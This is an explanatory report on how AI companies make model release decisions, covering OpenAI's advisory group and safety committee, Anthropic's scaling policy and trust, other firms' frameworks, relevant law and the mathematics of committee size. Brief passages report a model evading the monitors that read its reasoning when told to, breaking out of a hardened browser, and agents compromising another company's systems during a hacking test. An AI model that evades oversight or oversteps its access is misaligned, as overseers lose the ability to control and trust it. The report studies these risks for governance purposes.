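# How committee size and structure shape decisions to release AI models

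## What is a go or no-go decision, and what would a good one look like?

A go or no-go decision is the choice to release an AI model, release it with conditions, or hold it back. The phrase comes from rocketry, where a launch director polls the teams before lift-off. An AI company faces this decision each time a new model nears completion, and it is often made by a few executives, with staff who advise them and a board above them. The rules about how many people decide, how they vote, who picks them and who can overrule them may push the decision towards release or delay, whatever the model is like.

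Releasing a model can be risky because some capabilities can be used for both good and harm. A model that finds security holes for a bank can find them for a thief, and one that helps a student in a biology laboratory may help someone who wants to make a weapon. Several companies have therefore published safety frameworks, policies that specify which safeguards each capability needs and who decides.

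### From test results to release

OpenAI has described its chain of steps in some detail, and GPT-6 Astra went through it in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. For each, the concern is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks.

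The process starts with a Capabilities Report. Staff run automated tests, and for each one they choose beforehand a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that recommends for or against deployment. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts and laboratory studies. The scores alone do not determine the finding, because the framework allows for judgment based on all the evidence.

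With Astra, that judgment took more than three weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level. The model had a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws in a browser engine. Staff worried that it had seen those flaws in training, so they built a second test from 20 newer ones, during which Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. It also broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI settled on the higher rating even though the outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security laboratory whose results appear in OpenAI's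 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The next step is a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well that safeguard works, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

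The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which under the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the SAG, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its opinion. A board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For Astra, the Safeguards Report informed both the SAG's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released the model on 3 September.

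### Where a decision can fall

A company can make a go or no-go decision about at least five steps: further training, internal use, limited access, general release, and publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Some of these steps are much easier to reverse than others.

A pause in training causes a delay and little other harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. What a model does during training or testing can be harder to undo. Shortly before that pause, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, and no release decision could have prevented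 the incident, because it happened before any release.

Internal use is the stage that outsiders see least. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that built it, and argue that companies may start keeping their best systems in-house for competitive reasons. A company can cut off its staff's access within minutes, but if the model has already written code or helped to train its successor, its influence remains. OpenAI put a separate gate at this stage for Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

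Limited access and general release are both partly reversible as long as the model runs on the company's own computers. The company can ban a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out. Reversibility matters because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a test before release gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. Astra's release was a "go with conditions" because the model went to the general public while its strongest cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers.

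Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anyone can copy them, and anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's framework treats publication as a change that can call for a new review, even of a model already on sale. It seems right to require the most evidence for this step, since the company can't stop an unforeseen harm once it has begun.

### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful release is the release of a model whose risks were too high, and a wrongful hold is the delay or blocking of a model that was safe enough. A wrongful release may end up in the news, but a wrongful hold usually goes unnoticed because nobody learns what the shelved model would have done. Conditions on a release can also cause small wrongful holds. For example, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including work by people who defend computer systems.

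Suppose a hundred models come up for review, ninety safe and ten unsafe, and reviewers sort them by the warning signs they find.

| Warning signs | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| Some | 20 | 3 |
| Strong | 10 | 6 |

A lenient committee that holds back only models with strong signs of danger makes 10 wrongful holds and 4 wrongful releases. A strict committee that holds back every model with any sign of danger makes 30 wrongful holds and 1 wrongful release. Both see the same evidence and tell safe models from unsafe ones equally well. They differ only in how much reassurance they require before releasing a model.

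A third committee pays for better tests. It finds strong signs in 8 of the unsafe models and only 3 of the safe ones, and holds back those 11. That leaves 3 wrongful holds and 2 wrongful releases, fewer of both than the lenient committee made. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, distinguishes sensitivity (how well the judge tells the cases apart) from criterion (how much evidence the judge demands). If a company gives one more person a veto and then blocks more models, its criterion has changed, but that doesn't show whether it has become better at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

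### How much evidence is enough

The lenient and the strict committee cannot both be right about the same models, and what separates them is cost. Release is right when

*p × C < B*

where *p* is the probability of serious harm that release now would add, *C* is the cost of that harm, and *B* is the benefit forgone by waiting. Put another way, the committee should say go when *p* is below *B/C*.

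To apply this to the hundred models, assume that an unsafe model causes a severe harm one time in twenty and a safe model never does. Assume also that the harm costs $200 billion, which fits OpenAI's definition. Among models with no warning signs, 1 in 61 is unsafe, so the chance of harm is about 0.08% and the expected loss is about $160 million. With some signs, the chance is 0.65% and the expected loss is $1.3 billion. With strong signs, the chance is 1.9% and the expected loss is about $3.8 billion. If waiting would forgo $1 billion of benefit, the strict committee is right to release only the first group. If waiting would forgo $2 billion, the lenient committee is right to release the second group as well.

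In practice, every term is open to dispute. The harm falls mostly on outsiders, while the company loses the revenue from a delay. A committee that counts all the lost revenue but only the company's share of the harm will release too readily. The added risk also depends on rivals, since a dangerous capability already on sale elsewhere adds less risk when a second company sells it. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in that case, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that the company publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

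Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has moved further in this direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead comes close to the cost rule, providing for published reports on whether the risks of training or deploying its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The argument is valid as far as it goes, but any company in a race can make it, and it rests on the company's own guess about what its rivals would do. OpenAI's test requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without weighing benefits or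 setting a numerical limit.

The rule is also hard to apply when the harm is very large. If *C* is millions of lives, the acceptable *p* is smaller than any test can establish. Anthropic (2026) conceded something similar in February about one of its capability thresholds, which was getting harder to rule out confidently and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. The decision then depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. When OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it put that burden on those who thought Astra was below it.

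### Cautious is not the same as calibrated

The cost rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. Calibration is how closely the risk a decider states matches how often harm follows. For example, a committee that puts the risk at 1% for each of many models is well calibrated at that level if about one in a hundred of them causes serious harm.

A committee is more cautious when it sets a lower risk threshold for release. Suppose a committee releases a model only when it estimates the risk of serious harm at below 0.1%. If one in a hundred of those releases still ends in serious harm, the committee is understating the risk at least tenfold, and its strict threshold gives much less protection than its members believe. Another committee might estimate the risk at 5% for models whose true risk is 0.5%. It will look prudent, but it will hold back many models that the cost rule would release.

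Calibration isn't enough by itself either. In the example above, the average risk across all hundred models is 0.5%. A committee that stated 0.5% for every model would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because its estimates wouldn't distinguish riskier models from safer ones. Calibration is also hard to measure because severe harms are rare, and a committee that says only that it is "confident" gives no number to check.

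### What a company can choose

Seven features of a committee's design could plausibly affect its judgment or how much evidence it demands: its size, its voting rule, the default if it reaches no decision, who appoints it, who speaks first, whether its conclusions are advisory or binding, and whether there is one body or several. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list most of these in *How to design an AI ethics board*, an early inventory of design options. They group the options by a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The responsibilities they consider include overseeing model releases.

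Boards that could serve as precedents ranged from the 8 members of a Google advisory council to the 22 of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. A larger board should be able to be more diverse and take on more cases, while a smaller one should agree more easily but be more affected by one member's conflict of interest. The number of votes needed for a majority also depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those present. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend and the rule counts only those present, four are enough.

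Schuett and colleagues warned that setting the required majority or quorum too high could "bias the board towards inaction". Inaction delays a model's release if the board has to approve it, but allows the release if the board has to act to stop it.

Schuett and colleagues thought that a board keeps more independence if it chooses its own later members, and that a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. The first appointments also matter. Protests over two members of Google's council helped to end it within a week of its announcement. Schuett and colleagues doubted that many companies would agree to be bound by a board's decisions. Only Meta's board had binding power, and even under a binding contract a company could defy its board and pay the penalty. Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, showed the weakness of a board that can only advise.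 In 2022 it announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

The three authors favoured having more than one body as an extra layer of defence, though they saw that other teams might check less thoroughly if they relied on the board. Their list of design choices should also include the order of speaking, because members who hear a senior colleague first may follow that colleague against their own reading of the evidence. The paper relies on argument and a handful of cases, so it can show that these choices exist and suggest the direction of their effects, but not the size. The authors also thought abstract recommendations were very difficult to make.

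Later proposals cover more kinds of decisions and involve more decision-makers. Stix and colleagues want two bodies solely for internal use, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, because a committee that meets only before public release meets too late to prevent harms that begin inside the company. Anthropic has suggested that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. This would move part of the go or no-go decision outside the company.

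## Who decides at the leading AI companies?

The leading AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all published frameworks under which people inside the company, usually senior executives, approve a release. The companies differ in who advises those executives, who can stop them, and how much of the process they have put in writing. OpenAI's arrangements are unusually visible, partly because the attorneys general of two US states spent about a year reviewing its plan to restructure.

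### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of senior staff from several parts of the company. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, a role it expects to rotate. One person can therefore choose the whole group that advises them on releases. OpenAI reasonably aims to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but short renewable terms also mean that members who want to stay need the goodwill of the executive they advise.

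The framework does not give the group's size, its members' names or a voting rule. It may not need a voting rule, because the chair makes any final decision the group has to make. If nine of ten members think a model's safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the chair can still recommend deployment in the group's name, so the other nine in effect only advise the chair. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, but nothing in Appendix B requires the chair to pass on a dissent.

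The SAG decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it settles whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a good deal because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. On releases, though, the SAG only makes recommendations, and OpenAI asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction favours releasing a model with conditions over holding it back outright.

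OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", so the executives can still go ahead if the group is split, slow or short of evidence. A delay happens only if they agree to it or somebody above them steps in. Employees provide a weaker check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so an executive who rejects the group's advice should expect some colleagues to find out. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

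The SAG also depends on the staff who run the tests, and it is disputed whether their team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Appendix B gives that team no formal role, so disbanding it would not change the chain of decision, but it might affect the quality of the reports that start the chain.

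### The committee that can halt a release

Above the executives is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which began as an advisory body that could only make recommendations to the full board. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed the committee under Bret Taylor, with two other outside directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the head of preparedness and the chief scientist. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, so six of its nine members were reviewing their own employer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, became the tenth member in June.

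That review led OpenAI to announce, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, joined by D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The company's leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

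The next change came in October 2025, when OpenAI's original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns). The Foundation controls the Group and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charitable assets, and both set conditions about safety.

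The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out California's conditions. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must also give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the Group but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement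 alone.

Delaware obtained much the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the power to halt releases, the rule that directors consider only the mission, and the separate chair. It calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" but does not list the approval right.

### Reading the framework and the memorandum together

These texts seem at first to contradict each other. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership makes "all final decisions", and the board may reverse them. The SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can review what leadership did. Under the memorandum, the SSC has an approval right and can halt a release on its own.

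Most of the conflict disappears if Appendix B covers how the company's management reaches a decision and the memorandum covers what the Foundation, as the controlling owner, can do about it. On that reading, leadership makes the final decision within management, but the SSC can still block the release. The framework is also six months older than the memorandum, so it could not have described terms that OpenAI had yet to agree.

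One real difference remains, which is whether a release goes ahead by default. It does if the board can only reverse releases, but if the SSC has to approve them, each release waits until the SSC acts. The memorandum contains language of both kinds. The word "effective" suggests that the SSC can get the same result as a formal approval without signing off on each launch, perhaps because management would not proceed over its objection. The memorandum also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI announced in 2024 was oversight with a power to delay. Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing authority, according to Fortune (2025). It therefore seems more likely that a release proceeds unless the SSC objects. The contract would settle the matter, but the memorandum requires OpenAI to give it to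 the Attorney General, not to publish it.

It also matters whether the board or the committee has the power to stop a release. In October 2025 the Foundation's board had eight directors, including Altman, so a majority of all directors was five. The SSC had four members and did not include him. If the SSC decides by simple majority, which OpenAI has not confirmed, three members could halt a release that most of the board would have allowed.

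The committee has the formal power to stop a model that the framework would let through, but the memorandum does not let it order the release of a model that leadership prefers to hold. If the executives wrongly hold a model back, it is up to them or the full board to correct the mistake.

The Foundation's board granted the SSC its authority by a written resolution in September 2024, and a board can normally change what it has delegated. But the memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping the committee's halting power, so abolishing that power would probably break the agreement. Smaller changes, such as a new quorum or different members, would be easier. California would be entitled to advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives it no explicit veto.

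### Who sits on the Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation and the company are less separate than the organisation chart suggests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the Group's board, an overlap that OpenAI defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Three of the SSC's four members were therefore also directors of the company whose releases they could stop. In response, California required yearly training for these directors on their duties to each board. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but the Foundation was itself a large shareholder. It held 26% of the Group's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and had the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

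Both states also wanted, within a year, a second director who would serve only the Foundation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. At the Group, he is only a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was also among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

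His appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the Group's board, but California's requires "at least one current" Foundation director, in addition to the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer would not count. That reading may be too literal, since the condition is meant to ensure that more people at the Foundation have no seat at the company.

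In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's practices by joining. The statement appeared six days after OpenAI released Astra.

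The SSC now has five members if all four from November 2025 stayed. Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo as a member, and Kolter remains the chair. A simple majority is three votes with either four or five members, so the new seat would leave the number of votes needed to stop a release unchanged but make a tie less likely.

OpenAI may have another oversight body, a "Mission Advisory Council". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after the company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed this council, the SSC and the SAG, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. Neither the framework nor OpenAI's description of its structure mentions the council. They also urged OpenAI to keep a promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded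 assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluators can add to the evidence that decision-makers see, but Appendix B gives them no vote.

### The update that was due before a Critical model

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework also called for halting development of such a model until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

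OpenAI apparently did not make the update in time. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its page on the April 2025 version. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level under that framework. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, but none of their titles announces a revised framework.

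In OpenAI's defence, "we expect" is weaker than a promise, and its announcements did set stricter requirements for Astra, covering both people who misuse the model and harmful actions by the model itself. These were arguably a Critical standard, published in a different place. But the announcements dealt with safeguards and did not change who decides on a release. OpenAI's most dangerous model to date went through the same decision process as a less capable one. A revised Appendix B could have required more at the Critical level, such as a recorded SSC vote in favour.

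The rules for amending the framework may help to explain the delay. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as in the normal process. The executives whom the framework is meant to constrain therefore control its wording, unless the board steps in. In 2024, OpenAI had planned a stronger role for the SSC, which would approve an integrated safety and security framework. OpenAI has not explained how that plan relates to the amendment rule it adopted seven months later.

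### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's safety policy, must both approve a release, so either can in effect stop it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. How independent the officer's approval is depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

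Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company. Under the terms Anthropic described then, the trustees choose their successors and gain the power to elect a majority of the company's board. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust influences releases mainly through the directors it elects, who oversee the chief executive.

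If a comparison with the risks from competitors' models plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead, the two executives' approval is not enough, and both the board and the LTBT must also approve. This would apply if a new Claude model were too risky when judged alone, but the company argued that a rival already sells something just as dangerous. The extra check seems sensible, because a company under commercial pressure can easily talk itself into such an argument. OpenAI's rule for the same situation, described in the previous section, requires no approval from a higher body. The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "major role". If the two executives also judge whether the comparison played one, they control when the board and the LTBT get a vote.

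The LTBT has gained some influence over the evidence too. Since version 3.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly. The trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report, the company's published assessment of the dangers from its models, and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without that approval requirement, the company could choose sympathetic reviewers. But a Risk Report can cover all the models the company has deployed, so the power to have one reviewed doesn't give the trust a vote on each launch.

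Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review its Risk Reports once its models can replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For models at that level, it also recommends that every developer adopt internal controls strong enough to restrain its own chief executive. Anthropic has not committed to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and the recommended controls concern misuse of a model inside the company, not the power to release it. The recommendation is still slightly at odds with a procedure in which the chief executive is one of two people who decide.

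In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if no rule requires one. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which changed the LTBT's powers. Frequent revision lets Anthropic fix mistakes, which OpenAI's slower process did not do before Astra, but it also means that the current division of authority may change before the next model.

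### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve it. The company gave three examples: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It could deploy the model only after the appropriate body had accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. On paper these councils have more power than OpenAI's SAG, which only makes recommendations. But the framework left open which council would handle a given model, and what would happen if one approved and another objected.

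The other companies described simpler arrangements in their 2025 frameworks. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Anyone recommending a release to them must argue that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which is close to the cost rule in the previous section. At Meta, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk, then approves the release, asks for more testing, or requires further safeguards.

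Amazon sends a report of any dangerous capability to its chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice-president whose team developed the model. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards as part of deciding whether to release the model. The senior vice-president has the most to lose from a delay but probably also knows the model best. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, planned instead to assign a "risk owner" to each area of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A named individual cannot shift responsibility to a committee, but may lack the authority to stop a launch.

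### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure these processes are carried out. The law does not prescribe a committee, a number of decision-makers or an independent vote, so a company whose chief executive decides alone could comply by publishing that arrangement and following it.

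The European Union comes closer to regulating how companies structure these decisions. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. They can comply by, for example, giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. This separates the person who checks the risks from the people who want to release the model. But the Code does not give that executive a veto. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

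OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides these duties between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and its board of directors oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. Two boards therefore oversee the same model, one in Dublin and one at the Foundation. OpenAI's description of the Irish board's role includes no explicit power to halt a release, and the company refers readers to Appendix B for details of who approves a deployment.

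The legal framework changes what OpenAI's decision-makers have to consider. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far below the threshold for severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks under its own framework. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company has to write down why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This document draws on the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the legal framework, and the SSC and the Irish board both oversee material changes.

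The table lists the bodies that have a formal role in release decisions. The entries for the last five companies are based on their 2025 frameworks, and those for the LTBT's appointment and amendment are based on its 2023 terms.

| Body | Size | Who appoints it | Advisory or binding | Who can overrule it | What is not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | Not disclosed | Leadership | Advisory on releases | Leadership | Members; how often leadership rejects its advice |
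| OpenAI: leadership | One person, the chief executive or a designee | The board appoints the chief executive | Binding within management | SSC; Foundation board | Whether a designee has ever decided |
| OpenAI: SSC | Four in November 2025; probably five now | Foundation board | Binding when it halts a release | Possibly the Foundation board, within the limits of the memorandum | Voting rule; text of the approval contract |
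| Anthropic: chief executive and RSO | Two | The board appoints the chief executive | Binding | The board | Whether the two have ever disagreed |
| Anthropic: LTBT | Five at its founding | Existing trustees | Binding only where its approval is required | Stockholders, by changing the trust | Whether it has ever refused approval |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Binding | Not disclosed | Which council decides if several are involved |
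| Meta: leadership team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Binding | Not disclosed | Members; how they settle disagreements |
| Microsoft: executive officers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Binding | Not disclosed | When they delegate the decision |
| Amazon: senior leadership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Binding | Not disclosed | Who has the final word |
| xAI: risk owners | One for each risk area | Not disclosed | Unclear | Not disclosed | Whether they can stop a release |

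## Does a larger committee decide better?

Where their size is known, the bodies that decide on releases are small, and a company could add people to any of them. Whether adding people would make decisions more accurate depends on how often each member is right, how often members make the same mistake, and how well they prepare.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for larger groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that errors are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under those assumptions, a group with an odd number of members becomes more likely to be right as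 it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up right.

Suppose three people review a model and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. For *n* members who are each right with probability *p*, the same reasoning gives

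*P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)*

where the sum runs over every *k* above *n*/2, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to pick the *k* members who are right.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

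The gains shrink quickly. Going from one member to three adds eight percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds less than three. If members are right less than half the time, extra members make the group less accurate, because those who are right are more likely to be outvoted.

This can happen even when reviewers are right most of the time. Suppose that, of the hundred models from the first section, ninety safe and ten unsafe, each reviewer is right about 80% of the safe ones but only 40% of the unsafe ones, perhaps because the dangerous capabilities are hard to find. A reviewer deciding alone is right 76% of the time overall, with 18 wrongful holds and 6 wrongful releases. A majority of nine such reviewers makes about 2 wrongful holds and 7 wrongful releases. The larger committee makes far fewer mistakes in total, but more of the kind that could cause severe harm. Under the theorem,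 adding members reduces both kinds of error only if members are right more often than not about safe models and also about unsafe ones.

Condorcet's assumption that all members are equally good also fails when expertise is scarce. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in 90% of cases. Adding two generalists who are right 60% of the time lowers that to 87%, even though both are better than a coin toss. A company with three people who understand cyberattacks well may do better to let those three decide.

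### Reviewers who read the same report

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes are also correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room.

Members of a release committee usually rely heavily on the same evidence, the evaluation report. If GPT-6 Astra had already seen the flaws in its first browser test, as OpenAI's staff feared, everyone who relied on the score would have overrated the model in the same way. Adding ten people to read that score would not have exposed the problem, but the second test could.

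Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a group with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. Suppose an evaluation report points to the right answer for 85% of models, and each reviewer independently votes the way it points 80% of the time. One reviewer is right 71% of the time, a majority of three 78% and a majority of nine 84%, but no panel of any size can exceed 85%. When the report is misleading, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. If the company instead improved its tests until the report was right for 95% of models, a panel of three would be right 86% of the time, which is better than any panel could do with the weaker report.

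Correlation matters in much the same way when members estimate a quantity, such as the probability of serious harm, and the committee takes the average. Let every member's error have variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors. The error of the average then has variance

*v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n*

With *m* fully independent members, it would be *v/m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

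*m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If the correlation between members' errors, *r*, is 0.3, three members count as 1.9 independent ones, five as 2.3 and nine as 2.6. The number never exceeds 1/*r*, or about 3.3, however large the committee is. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives upper bounds of this kind for information sources in general.

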